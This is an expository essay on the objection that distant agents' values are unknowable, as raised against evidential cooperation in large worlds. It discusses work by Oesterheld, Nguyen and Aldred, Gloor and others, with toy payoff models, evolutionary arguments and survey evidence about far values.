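# The unknowable-values objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

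## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds, and why does it need to know what others value?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea in decision theory about how to act if the universe contains very many agents whom nobody on Earth will ever meet. Some of those agents presumably make decisions much as people here do. If a person chooses to benefit those agents' values, she gains evidence that they, facing a similar choice, benefit hers, and according to ECL this evidence is a reason to do it. Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the research now lists it as ECL. In this literature, "multiverse" means any universe or set of universes large enough to hold very many agents, most of them beyond our causal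 reach, so a single infinite universe would qualify.

The unknowable-values objection is that nobody can find out what those distant agents value. If that is true, even a person who accepts everything else about ECL cannot use it to decide what to do.

### From a copy to a distant agent

The argument for ECL starts from the twin prisoner's dilemma, a game played against a copy of oneself. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred's introduction to ECL, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), uses a version in which a player can press one button to get $1 for herself or another to give $2 to her exact copy. The copy has the same two buttons. Neither sees the other's choice before making her own, they will never interact again, and each cares only about her own money.

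| | Copy gives | Copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | $2 each | player $0, copy $3 |
| **Player keeps** | player $3, copy $0 | $1 each |

Under causal decision theory, the right action is the one with the best causal effects. The player's choice has no effect on the copy's, and whatever the copy does, she gets $1 more by keeping than by giving. So she keeps, the copy keeps for the same reason, and each gets $1. Under evidential decision theory, the right action is the one with the best expected outcome given that it is chosen. The copy reasons the same way as the player, so her pressing "give" is strong evidence that the copy gives too. She therefore compares $2 for giving with $1 for keeping, and gives.

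The reasoning still holds if the other player is somewhat less similar to her. Let p be the probability that the other player gives if she gives, and q the probability that the other player gives if she keeps. Giving is then worth 2p to her and keeping is worth 1 + 2q, so giving is better whenever p − q is greater than one half. The difference p − q is her acausal influence on the other player, and with an exact copy it equals 1. Nguyen and Aldred ask the reader to imagine it shrinking as the other player becomes less like her: a copy wearing shoes of another colour, a copy who has spent a year somewhere else, an identical twin, a random human, a random alien, and a random intelligent being of any kind, natural or artificial. Few people would claim an influence of one half over a random alien.

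Even if our choice has only a weak influence on each of the other agents, its total effect can be large when there are many of them. Oesterheld adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the term "superrationality", in which each of 20 people chooses between $5 for herself and $2 for each of the other 19. Each receives $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps. By the same calculation as before, giving pays when a player's influence on each of the others exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percent, and this threshold falls as players join. In a multiverse the number of players may be enormous. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents do not correlate with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the others only 1 percent more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion agents who do correlate with us, our cooperating still means ten million additional cooperators.

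None of this requires contact. The player never checks what her copy did and only needs to know beforehand that it reasons as she does, a point Oesterheld also made in a forum thread inviting comments on a draft. The agent she helps also doesn't have to be the one who helps her. Nguyen and Aldred illustrate this with three agents who know that they make decisions in very similar ways. Agent A can take $1 or give B $4. B can take $1 or give C $5. C can take $2 or give A $7. B can do nothing for A, but A can describe her choice as one between keeping and giving, and C, who can help A as A can help B, will probably describe hers in the same way. If A gives, she should expect C to give too, so she would get $7 instead of $1.

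The argument so far assumes that the world is large and that causal decision theory is not the correct account of rational choice. Both assumptions are open to dispute. In their companion FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections* (2024), Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that causal decision theory has a lot of academic support, but add that ECL does not depend on evidential decision theory in particular, since some other non-causal theories also favour cooperating with a near-copy. Someone who raises the unknowable-values objection can grant both assumptions. She can also grant that our decisions correlate well enough with those of agents whose values differ from ours, which DiGiovanni doubts in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). She objects to the next step, which requires knowing what those agents value.

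### The function that cooperators share

In each of these games the players want dollars, and everyone knows it. But agents across a multiverse want different things, which is why they can gain from one another. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of others by building a happy society full of art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has almost no way left to make her world more interesting, but could easily relieve a lot of suffering there. Both agents achieve more of what they value if each serves the other's goal.

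To generalise from such pairs, Oesterheld proposes that every cooperator maximise one compromise utility function in her own part of the multiverse:

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

Each u is the utility function of one cooperator, a numerical measure of how good that agent considers an outcome, and each w is the weight that the compromise gives to that function. The economist John Harsanyi proved that U must be a weighted sum if it meets a mild condition, namely that U ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator likes it at least as much. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that cooperators reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all use the same sum. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

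An agent who wants to act on this formula has to estimate both the utility functions and their weights. For each value system, the agent needs to estimate whether a given action raises or lowers u, and by how much. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with many sets of weights, including one that puts all the weight on the agent's own values. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights and suggests choosing them so that every cooperator expects the same gain from the compromise. Setting the weights this way requires a good deal of information about how many agents hold each value system, what resources they control and how they would fare without cooperation. Gloor (2018), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, similarly describes the ideal function as one that reflects the distribution of values among all cooperators.

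"Counting everyone equally" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each utility function, because multiplying a function by 100 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Treutlein argues against letting that choice of scale determine the compromise by default.

Suppose an action lowers utility by 1 unit on an agent's own values, which have a weight of 1, and also affects another value system, which has a weight of 100 because so many cooperators hold it. If the action is equally likely to raise or lower that system's utility by one unit, the system's expected contribution is zero, and the agent's own loss means she should not act. Complete ignorance about what others want therefore means that only her own values affect the decision, however much weight the others have. Slight evidence can be enough to change the decision. If the odds are 51 to 49 that the action raises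 the other system's utility, the expected contribution is 100 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 2, which exceeds her loss of 1, so she should act.

### Five preconditions, and the third in particular

Oesterheld sets out five conditions that an agent must meet for cooperation with her to work. All are necessary.

1. She cares, at least to some extent, about states of the world, and not only about her own actions or states of mind.
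2. She cares about what happens in the parts of the multiverse where other cooperators may live.
3. Other cooperators can infer and understand her values in sufficient detail.
4. They have some power to promote those values.
5. Promoting them produces gains, so that everyone is better off than without cooperation.

The fourth condition fails for a species that cares only about its own members if those members could not exist under our laws of physics. The fifth fails if two rulers have equal stocks of steel and one wants only paperclips while the other wants only staples, because any steel a ruler uses for the other's goal takes the same amount away from her own.

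The third condition, knowable values, requires that others be able to work out what she wants. For ECL to guide her actions, she must also be able to work out what some of them want, or to influence later agents who can. Oesterheld does not ask for complete knowledge. He points out that most people cannot describe even their own values in detail, yet still manage to help each other. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who help each other share a biology and usually a language, and can ask each other what they want.

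Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has argued that human values are fragile, in that pursuing them with one apparently minor component left out may produce a nearly worthless result. In his example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. If the values of other evolved species are also fragile, a gift based on a mostly correct picture of their values could be worth almost nothing to those species.

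Oesterheld accepts that human values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates the degree. A world of monotonous happiness still seems to him far better than one full of suffering, though he allows that this judgement may reflect his own priorities. More importantly, he replies that a cooperator only needs to benefit many other cooperators, whoever they are. Whether that makes her task easier depends on how values are distributed, and he sketches two possibilities. Values may form small, tight clusters with empty space between them, in which case an action that narrowly misses the values it was meant to serve benefits nobody. Or they may fill a compact region, in which case the same action benefits someone with similar values. He leans towards the second because he thinks the clusters on Earth are partly accidents of history, and a large multiverse would contain civilisations whose scriptures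 combined the rules of the Bible and the Quran in other ways. That is a reasonable guess about variations on human culture, but it is weaker support for a claim about species with a different evolutionary past, which also depends on separate evidence about how evolution shapes values.

### Three forms of the objection

Oesterheld raises this problem himself several times in the 2017 paper. He reports that many people had put a version of it to him "in private conversation", arguing that because we are so uncertain about other value systems, we should focus on our own. The objection can take at least three forms, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

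One form of the objection concerns whether ECL can tell us which policies to support. Someone who accepts ECL and wants to know whether to campaign for or against mass surveillance, abortion, the legalisation of marijuana or the death penalty (the examples are Oesterheld's) has to know which side raises U. He concedes that at present this appears impossible to say. The difficulty is that for most distant value systems we cannot tell even whether a policy on Earth would raise or lower their utility, so their contributions to U cancel out in expectation. Other kinds of action may require much less knowledge.

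A second form of the objection is about prevalence. Even someone who has an accurate description of another value system and knows exactly how to promote it still needs to know how many cooperators hold it, and so how much weight to give it, before she diverts resources from her own goals. In an appendix to the paper, Oesterheld states the criticism that we will never be sure enough how common any other value system is, so in practice we should never take any specific one into account except our own. This argument assumes that we know more about how common our own values are, which he disputes.

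The remaining form is about competence, and it depends on the ignorance being mutual. In a footnote, Nguyen and Aldred explain why our ability to benefit distant agents matters even if we only care whether they benefit us. If we predictably fail to benefit others, they have no reason to want to cooperate with us. And if we cooperate only when others know how to benefit us, we make it more likely that they adopt the same policy. Nguyen and Aldred argue that it is better to cooperate if agents on average know enough about each other to make it worthwhile. But our own competence is among the best evidence about that average, so a person who cannot work out what distant agents want has grounds to expect that they cannot work out what she wants either.

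In Nguyen and Aldred's toy model, agents are perfectly competent at benefiting one another, but the model can be adapted to estimate how much competence the argument needs. Of a million agents, 10,000 share the chooser's values and the rest have values she is neutral about. Each agent can either keep, producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents. The chooser's decision raises the probability of a matching decision by 0.002 for agents who share her values and by 0.001 for the others. Keeping then brings about $21 to her values and cooperating about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents with other values. If those agents achieve less than roughly 69 percent of the good they intend for her, keeping is the better choice. If cooperators could produce $30 worth of value instead of $3, about 5 percent would be enough. The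 amount of knowledge that ECL requires therefore depends heavily on how large the gains from cooperation are, which nobody has measured. Nguyen and Aldred expect agents to be "fairly competent" at benefiting one another, but grant that for humans today it seems close to impossible to reason out the exact values of an alien civilisation.

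## What can evolution and human psychology tell us about distant values?

When Nguyen and Aldred grant that humans today can hardly work out an alien civilisation's values, they mean its exact values. Someone who asks how those values arose might get a rougher picture. On conventional views of physics, Oesterheld notes, almost every inhabitant of the multiverse either evolved or descends from beings that did. (The main exceptions are probably Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance out of random fluctuations, and they have no significant effect on the universe.) This suggests a reply to the unknowable-values objection:

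1. Nearly all distant agents evolved or descend from agents that did.
2. Evolving populations on different planets face some of the same selection pressures.
3. Those pressures favour certain attitudes wherever they occur.
4. So these attitudes are common across the multiverse, while attitudes that depend on one planet's history are rare.

Reciprocity is the usual example of an attitude that selection could favour in many places. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, and that after each encounter the two meet again with probability w. In a population whose members help at a first meeting and afterwards help only those who helped them last time, a creature that never helps gains b from each partner once and nothing after that. Two reciprocators each gain b − c at every encounter, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w), which is more than b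 whenever w × b exceeds c. If b is three times c, any chance above one in three of meeting again is enough. The creatures need memory and the ability to recognise individuals, but the calculation does not depend on their anatomy or their planet.

Oesterheld draws modest conclusions from this kind of reasoning. He is "reasonably confident" that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can reciprocate. He is surer that extraterrestrials care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, though some will care about them a lot and many may want to preserve local traditions in general. Concern for other agents' preferences is universal in the sense that many kinds of agents share it, while concern for the Bible or the United States is idiosyncratic because it belongs to one group or place. The claim about these idiosyncratic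 concerns needs little evolutionary theory. The claim about reciprocity depends on how reliably selection produces the same attitudes, and Oesterheld addresses this in one short paragraph that refers readers to introductions to evolutionary psychology and ethics.

### Sampling human values and modelling their origins

Oesterheld describes two ways researchers could investigate the values of distant agents. They could survey the values of people on Earth who accept the reasoning behind ECL or, because there are so few of them, of humans in general. This would give detailed information, but about agents who may be unusual. Researchers could also model the processes that generate and select values, including biological evolution, cultural evolution and the transition to artificial intelligence, and derive predictions about other planets. Modelling could in principle produce a map of values across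 the multiverse, but Oesterheld thinks it is probably very difficult to predict how these processes play out. He therefore proposes combining the two methods by starting with human attitudes and asking, for each one, whether evolution systematically favours it or humans have it by accident.

Surveys of humans cannot by themselves show which attitudes other intelligent species are more likely to share. Suppose that, before looking at humans, we considered every possible frequency of an attitude among intelligent species equally likely. Once we find the attitude in humans, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-in-three probability that the next species shares it. But the rule gives the same probability for fairness, a love of music and a fear of snakes. Surveying more cultures would not help much, because all humans share their ancestry and so amount to roughly one observation. To justify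 expecting fairness elsewhere more than a fear of snakes, we need an account of how each arose.

Oesterheld found little data when he tried to sample the values of likely cooperators. He looked at David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey of philosophers, which included Newcomb's problem, a puzzle on which evidential and causal decision theory give different answers. If the philosophers who chose the non-causal answer had distinctive moral views, those views might be common among cooperators elsewhere. The strongest correlation he reports between that choice and any other opinion is 0.15, and the correlation with answers to a standard moral dilemma was too weak to mention. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, members favoured the non-causal answer by about ten to one. Surveys of this and two related communities found their members overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned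 about animals. Oesterheld treats this as weak evidence because early adopters of an idea may be unlike those who come later, just as the average computer user of 1970 was unlike the average user today.

### Why only far values matter

Even if reciprocity is common, it is an attitude towards neighbours. The condition that w × b exceeds c can hold only between creatures that may meet again, and w is zero for two agents in different parts of the multiverse. Selection for reciprocity therefore does not directly favour caring about strangers one will never meet, and a species could treat its neighbours fairly while being indifferent to everyone else.

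The values that matter for ECL are an agent's far values, meaning what it wants to happen in places remote from it. Oesterheld illustrates how these can differ from near values with people who support legalising cannabis but would feel uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it regularly. Cooperators live so far apart that we do not need to know how aliens want their friends to behave, and they do not need to know this about us. Oesterheld includes every far preference that guides an agent's choices, whether or not the agent would call it moral.

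Oesterheld draws on construal level theory to learn about far values. This theory from social psychology, summarised by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman in 2010, holds that people tend to think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant, and that they think abstractly in similar ways about distance in space, time, social relation and likelihood. If so, studies of how people think about future generations or foreign societies can provide a first guess at how they would think about alien civilisations. Abstract thinking also focuses on the central features of a situation. Oesterheld infers that far values are less fragile than near ones, so a cooperator could get many details wrong and still do some good. He also cites Napier and Luguri's finding that thinking abstractly weakens people's preference for loyalty, authority and purity, all of which tend to favour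 one's own tribe.

Oesterheld sees good reasons to expect the theory to apply to many other species of human-level intelligence. Every animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, but planning, making specialised tools and living in large societies also require thinking about things that are absent. Any species that builds a civilisation therefore probably has some capacity for abstract thought. This is plausible, but it concerns how aliens think about distant places more than what they want to happen there. Abstract thinking preserves whatever an agent considers central, so if a species considered rank central to a good society, its far values would presumably be about rank.

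### What people want for a future society

Almost no studies examine how humans care about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld relies mainly on research about the human future. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with a total of 595 participants, who imagined society in 2050 after a particular change. In the first three studies, the changes were the mitigation of climate change, looser abortion laws and legal marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, inequality, education and technology, and in people's values, warmth, morality and competence. The researchers then related these ratings to what participants supported in the present, such as whether they would act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician.

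Across the topics, only the expectation that a change would make society more benevolent was consistently and uniquely associated with support for it. By benevolent, Bain and colleagues meant warmer and more moral. (Oesterheld includes competence in benevolence, but the researchers treated it as a separate trait.) Participants were also somewhat more likely to support a change that they expected to reduce crime, poverty and disease, but this effect did not persist once the researchers controlled for benevolence, according to an extract in the blog post *What About The Future Matters?*. That does not show that people are indifferent to future poverty, because someone who expects less crime probably also expects kinder people, and it is hard to separate the two expectations with samples of this size.

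The post questions the statistics and suggests that people talk about the distant future mainly to show their associates that they support norms of good behaviour. If so, the answers may reveal little about what people would give up for a distant society, and only preferences that guide action count for ECL. It is also uncertain which way the influence runs, since a person who already dislikes marijuana may conclude that legalising it would make people worse. People who share the far value of benevolence can still campaign on opposite sides. Bain said, in Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), that the focus on character "cuts both ways", since a persuasive argument that legal marijuana harms morality might turn people against it.

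Oesterheld is cautious about the study too. Participants did not evaluate the overall welfare of the societies they imagined, so they may have valued kindness as a sign of welfare. Findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and people may feel differently about aliens than about their own descendants. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim, for example, probably also differ a good deal on what counts as benevolent behaviour. He concludes that the results should for now illustrate the method rather than guide action.

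Later research supports part of the finding. *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Participants were more willing to act on climate change if they believed that doing so would produce a more moral and caring community. This belief predicted willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important, and political ideology, age and gender did not explain the relationship. Oesterheld lists this study among those with similar findings, but economic and scientific development also motivated participants, though the strength of that effect varied between countries. A recent review, *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025), reports that people around the world act to make future communities more cohesive, despite significant national differences. A wish for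 distant people to be kind to one another therefore seems widespread among humans, but the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that they want little else.

All this research concerns future humans, many of whom will be the participants' own descendants. Concern for all possible future generations is less common. *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this concern, and about 20 percent of the 6,866 participants showed it. ECL requires only some concern for remote places, so more than a fifth of people might qualify. Still, the humans whose distant values matter most may be a minority who differ from the average survey participant.

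### Which agents take part

Nguyen and Aldred infer from this kind of difference that agents who practise ECL are more likely to care about happiness and suffering than about matters specific to Earth, such as the value of the traditional family, because these agents are selected for their concern about remote places. They conclude that we might therefore give more weight to concerns that do not depend on location.

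Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of agents care mainly about welfare and 80 percent care mainly about the customs of their own society. If half of the first group but only 5 percent of the second care about places they can never reach, the pool of possible cooperators is 14 percent of all agents, with 10 percentage points from the first group and 4 from the second. Agents who care mainly about welfare then make up about 71 percent of the pool, although most agents outside it care mainly about customs.

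This argument is better than an appeal to human averages because it does not assume that humans are typical. But it shows only that cooperators care about what happens in places beyond their reach, and welfare is one of many things they could care about there. An agent might instead want every civilisation to worship a god, accumulate knowledge or organise families in one particular way. We still need some reason to think that evolved agents often care about happiness and suffering.

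Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Nguyen and Aldred quote, suggests another way the range of values might narrow. Human values have become more individualistic and more cosmopolitan over time. Ngo asks the reader to imagine that such trends are strong enough to leave only a handful of realistic outcomes for a society that spreads between galaxies. Ngo's toy example has two such societies, one that puts individual happiness first and whose members are often solitary, and another that puts meaningful relationships first and whose members often suffer for love. Each could spend a tenth of its time on the other's goal and consider this a very good deal.

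If values do converge in this way, a cooperator needs to learn a few patterns instead of an enormous number of separate value systems. Ngo imagines this convergence but doesn't claim that it will happen. *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, a study of ordinary people's utopias in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, provides a human parallel. Most of the samples converged on four visions, labelled Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious, though their popularity differed between countries. The parallel is limited because people in these countries belong to one species and have been exchanging ideas for centuries. Ngo also supposes that we would recognise the possible outcomes only after studying psychology and sociology very deeply, so the suggestion is more useful to our successors than to us.

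### One species and many possible stories

Oesterheld warns against "just-so stories", plausible tales about why some human practice had to evolve. The danger is serious here because nobody can check these stories against a second civilisation. It is equally easy to explain why selection favours kindness to strangers, who may become useful partners, or hostility to them, since they compete for food and land. Someone who already hopes that aliens are kind will find the first story more convincing.

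Reciprocity is only partly reassuring, because creatures that return favours also need some way to deal with cheats. Oesterheld points out that a preference for retaliation is adaptive in social animals with good memories. An alien sense of fairness might therefore include a wish to see wrongdoers suffer, even on distant planets, and a cooperator who reduced suffering there would frustrate that wish. Values also depend on how a species lives. If intelligence arose in a species organised like an ant colony, in which close relatives do nearly everything together, selection could produce complete devotion to the colony and little interest in fair dealing between individuals. The theory of reciprocity specifies the conditions under which an attitude should evolve, but not how many intelligent species meet them.

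### Idealising other agents' values

Anyone who tries to infer another agent's values must also decide which version of those values to serve. Oesterheld imagines a thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. Her stated preference is to drink the water, but her idealised preference, what she would want if she knew the facts, is to leave it alone. Most people think a helper should follow her idealised preference.

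It is less clear how to treat preferences that would change in response to moral arguments. The outcome may depend on which argument a person hears first, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affects even philosophers' judgements about thought experiments. A helper may also favour the arguments she finds convincing, which are usually the ones that led her to her own view. For example, Oesterheld describes himself as primarily a utilitarian, and he is tempted to suppose that deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, would support intervening in it if they properly considered the suffering of wild animals. But an environmentalist could equally suppose that Oesterheld would want wilderness left alone if he spent more time contemplating its beauty. He calls this "superrationalizing", or using the theory to justify what one wanted to do anyway.

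The same habit can make values look more convergent than they are. If we remove from an alien morality whatever we see as a product of ignorance or prejudice, what remains will naturally resemble our own. Oesterheld proposes idealising each agent's values only in ways that the agent itself would accept, which gives us evidence that others will treat our values in the same way. He admits that this solves the problem only in theory. We would need to know what distant agents think about changing their own minds, which is probably harder to discover than what they want now. Some people also regard the gap between near and far values as a bias that reflection would remove. For agents who accept that view, the details that abstract thinking leaves out would matter again.

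### Values that did not evolve

Agents created by evolved beings may not share their values. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create artificial superintelligence eventually, because evolution did not design minds to be easy to maintain or improve. Since it may be hard to program such a system to pursue its makers' goals, its values may differ from theirs. Aldred argues that the values of misaligned AIs, which don't share their makers' goals, are probably spread more evenly over all possible values than those of biological civilisations or aligned AIs. If most agents who practise ECL are misaligned AIs, evolutionary reasoning applies to only a minority of these agents. It is a separate question whether misaligned AIs make decisions similarly enough to us to count as correlated agents.

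Misaligned AIs would weaken the reply less than it might seem if their goals were spread evenly. Suppose that these AIs have 90 percent of the weight in the compromise utility function and divide it equally among a million unrelated goals. Each goal then has less than one ten-thousandth of one percent. If evolved agents have the other 10 percent, and a tenth of that goes to a concern for welfare, welfare has 1 percent, over 10,000 times as much as any single AI goal. Someone choosing one goal to promote would still do best to choose welfare, provided that a given effort advances each goal by a similar amount. The calculation fails if the AIs' weight is concentrated on a few goals. Similar methods of building AI on many planets might repeatedly produce the same few goals, and we could not learn what they are by studying evolution.

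## Can we help other value systems without knowing them well?

An action may increase the value of the compromise utility function even if the person taking it cannot describe most of the values in that function. Oesterheld proposes two classes of action that might do this. One requires no present knowledge of other agents' values, provided that somebody will acquire that knowledge and use it later. The other uses the little we already know to try to benefit many value systems at once.

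### Preparing for agents who will know more

We can research ECL without already knowing what distant agents value, since finding that out is one of the research's aims. We can also tell other people about the idea. Oesterheld reasons that a supporter who persuades two others to cooperate achieves twice as much as she would by cooperating alone. Those two can persuade others, and so on until nobody is left who is willing to think about something so speculative. But recruitment helps distant agents only if some of the recruits, or their successors, eventually learn enough to do more than recruit.

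Research is also risky, because someone who discovers that her own values would lose from the compromise may back out. If she does, that is evidence that agents elsewhere also back out when they would lose. Oesterheld therefore thinks people should commit to cooperating before they investigate who gains.

The agents who eventually learn what others value may be AI systems. Oesterheld compares two ways of designing such a system. Its makers could instruct it to identify cooperators across the multiverse, work out their values and pursue the weighted sum. Or they could give it their own values and ensure it reasons correctly about decision theory, so that it finds the compromise itself. He prefers the second design because it protects against human error. If ECL turns out to be a mistake, a system instructed to cooperate would waste Earth's resources on aliens, whereas one with its makers'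 values could notice the mistake and stop.

Nguyen and Aldred suggest that humans can also take part now by committing to do their best from now on for the aggregate values of the agents with whom they practise ECL, and work out the details later. The proposal is meant to address the problem that distant agents face different options. Suppose another agent can either keep $1 or give it up so that we receive $10, while we can transfer any sum to her. It is unclear which transfer would match her giving up the dollar. But if she and we are both deciding whether to make the general commitment, our choices can match even though the resulting actions differ.

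For this to work, the commitment has to be natural enough that many different agents think of it, and they must be able to bind themselves to it and approach the decision from similar positions. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic about all of this. A commenter on their FAQ called it a "huge crux" for how common ECL is and how much it matters to us, and was unconvinced, but found the claim plausible enough to count somewhat in ECL's favour. The doubt seems reasonable, since an agent might instead think of a fixed rule for dividing its resources, or of promising to help only those it understands, and would then be making a different decision from ours. Nguyen and Aldred also know of unpublished work arguing that differences in agents' options make ECL irrelevant, but they believe these differences only reduce its expected value.

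### Serving several value systems at once

Rough knowledge of a few value systems can be enough to choose between two actions. Suppose we can describe five value systems, including our own, and each has an expected weight of 0.05 in the compromise. We know so little about the values that hold the other 0.75 that the expected effect of any action on them is zero. Action A raises utility by 10 on our own values and does nothing for the other four systems. Action B raises utility by 4 on each of the five. A then scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and B scores 5 × 0.05 × 4 = 1.0, so B is better.

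B might also backfire. If B has a probability q of lowering utility by 4 instead of raising it for each of the other four systems, it scores 0.05 × [4 + 16(1 − 2q)]. This falls to 0.5, the score of A, when q reaches 31.25 percent. If B's failures instead left the other systems' utility unchanged, B would score higher than A until the chance of failure reached 62.5 percent. We can therefore tolerate only half the chance of failure when a mistake hurts the agents we are trying to help, so we need to know more about their values.

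Oesterheld's main candidates for actions like B are those that serve universal concerns. He imagines a group of people who share a few concerns, such as justice, welfare and freedom, but also have many idiosyncratic ones, such as their own comfort or their tribe. The idiosyncratic concerns may together have a large weight in the compromise, but there are so many of them that a single action can serve only a tiny part of that total. Moving resources to the shared concerns therefore usually raises the compromise utility function. Some idiosyncratic concerns may have no positive weight once we count their opponents. For example, many people like Marxism, Islam or the United States, but many others dislike them.

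Oesterheld uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's division of morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity to decide which moral attitudes to encourage, and he recommends care and fairness. An alien who values loyalty probably wants loyalty to its own group, and gains nothing if Americans become more loyal to America. But even two agents who both care about fairness can want opposite policies, because a progressive may consider inequalities of wealth unfair while a libertarian considers redistribution unfair. A cooperator who misjudges which policy the other agent wants makes the kind of error that eliminates action B's lead.

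Oesterheld acknowledges that the case for universal concerns is weaker than it first appears. It depends on an agent's values being a simple sum of universal and idiosyncratic parts. But most people probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold, so diverting resources from it before then would leave them worse off overall. Other agents may have only idiosyncratic concerns, so they would lose from a compromise that moves resources to universal ones and have no reason to join it.

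### Extremes, quarrels and resources

We can sometimes tell that a person's values are far from the average among cooperators without knowing where the average lies. Utilitarians, for example, care only about welfare, whereas most cooperators presumably care about many other things too. Oesterheld concludes that it would be good to persuade utilitarians to give other concerns some weight, and more generally to promote moral pluralism. He admits that it is unclear which concerns to add and how much weight they should get. The argument therefore gives a rough direction for moral persuasion, but persuading a utilitarian to adopt the wrong concern may not bring them any closer to the average.

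ECL can also guide us on contested policies such as abortion, even if we cannot tell which side the compromise favours. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should agree to redirect part of their spending to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries. Someone who doesn't know which side is more popular among distant agents can endorse this, because campaigning for either side has zero expected value for her, while supporting the shared cause has positive expected value.

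She can also try to make peace between groups whose goals she doesn't share. Oesterheld considers two groups on Earth, with equally common values, playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The combined payoff is 4 with two cooperators, 3 with one and 2 with none, so a mediator who practises ECL has a reason to persuade either group to cooperate. But she needs to know the payoffs. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, persuading only one group would lower the combined payoff from 2 to 1.

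Nguyen and Aldred make a still more general guess about distant values, that agents who think about ECL tend to want more resources and so would welcome more opportunities for trade. Resources and trade are broad proxies, goals that we pursue because many value systems would probably gain from them. But more resources on Earth help a distant agent only if somebody here uses them for that agent's values. Oesterheld finds a similar difficulty with increasing people's capabilities. ECL gives us a reason to help people achieve goals that are probably common elsewhere, even if we do not share them. But greater capabilities also help people with opposed goals, and some reforms only transfer power from one group to another. He doubts that raising capabilities will often be a top priority, although sharing knowledge may sometimes take few enough resources to be worthwhile.

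Greater willingness to trade is a better proxy, because parties normally agree to an exchange only if both expect to gain. Nguyen and Aldred therefore want future AI systems to be cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not the AIs share human goals.

### Fragile values and shared dislikes

All these proposals assume that an imperfect attempt to help someone still does some good, which may be false if values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes. Oesterheld points out that Yudkowsky was writing about how to give an AI human values. Such an AI might know exactly what humans want and still not care, whereas a cooperator already wants to help and lacks only knowledge of what others value.

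Her lack of knowledge matters little for action B if values fill a compact region, because when B misses its target it probably still benefits agents with similar values, so its score hardly changes. If values form isolated clusters, a miss benefits nobody, and B is the better choice only if it misses less than 62.5 percent of the time. Nobody has mapped the values of other species, so we don't know how values are distributed.

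Fragility may matter less for preventing bad outcomes than for creating good ones, because a good future may need many features at once, while great suffering alone can make a future bad. Oesterheld observes that value systems that differ on what the future should look like often overlap on what to avoid, such as war, premature death and extinction. He thinks this is a reason to study how to make AI failures less terrible, though he does not expect it to be a top intervention and notes that researchers have found it difficult to do concrete work on it.

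Lukas Finnveden gives an example of how large this effect could be. If ten times as many agents share your conception of suffering as share your conception of a good future, but your decisions correlate with theirs only half as strongly on average, work to reduce suffering would become five times as valuable. This estimate depends on distant agents agreeing that suffering is bad, and retaliatory agents may not agree.

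### Can people apply these rules?

Lukas Gloor, in a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends simple rules that approximate the compromise, because calculating it for every decision would take too much effort. But he questions whether humans can get the details right enough to gain anything. One difficulty is that an action can be good for the compromise as a whole but bad for some of its members. For example, there might be ten equally common value systems, each with one supporter, and a popular project that is worth 1 to nine of the systems and −1 to the tenth. Each supporter who chooses the project raises the compromise utility function. But if all ten choose it, the tenth system loses 10, so its supporter would have done better to stay out.

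To avoid this result, cooperators have to look for opportunities to help values that popular projects neglect, which are often the values they understand least. Gloor also warns that people may follow a different rule from the one they believe they are following. Someone with popular values may settle for crude reasoning because it leads to popular projects. Supporters of unusual values don't have that reason to settle for it, so the first person should not expect them to make the same choice. Supporters of unusual values can make the opposite mistake if they put all their effort into popular projects and trust somebody elsewhere to look after their own values carefully, because they are then less careful than they need others to be.

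Gloor's practical proposal limits the compromise to value systems that we can observe on Earth. A cooperator would:

- weight each system by the number and influence of its supporters who take ECL seriously, and then even out these weights to correct for accidents of history;
- ask its supporters which projects matter most to them;
- change projects that harm other systems, and concentrate on work she does better than other cooperators on Earth;
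- occasionally pick an unfamiliar value system at random and spend an hour thinking about how to benefit it.

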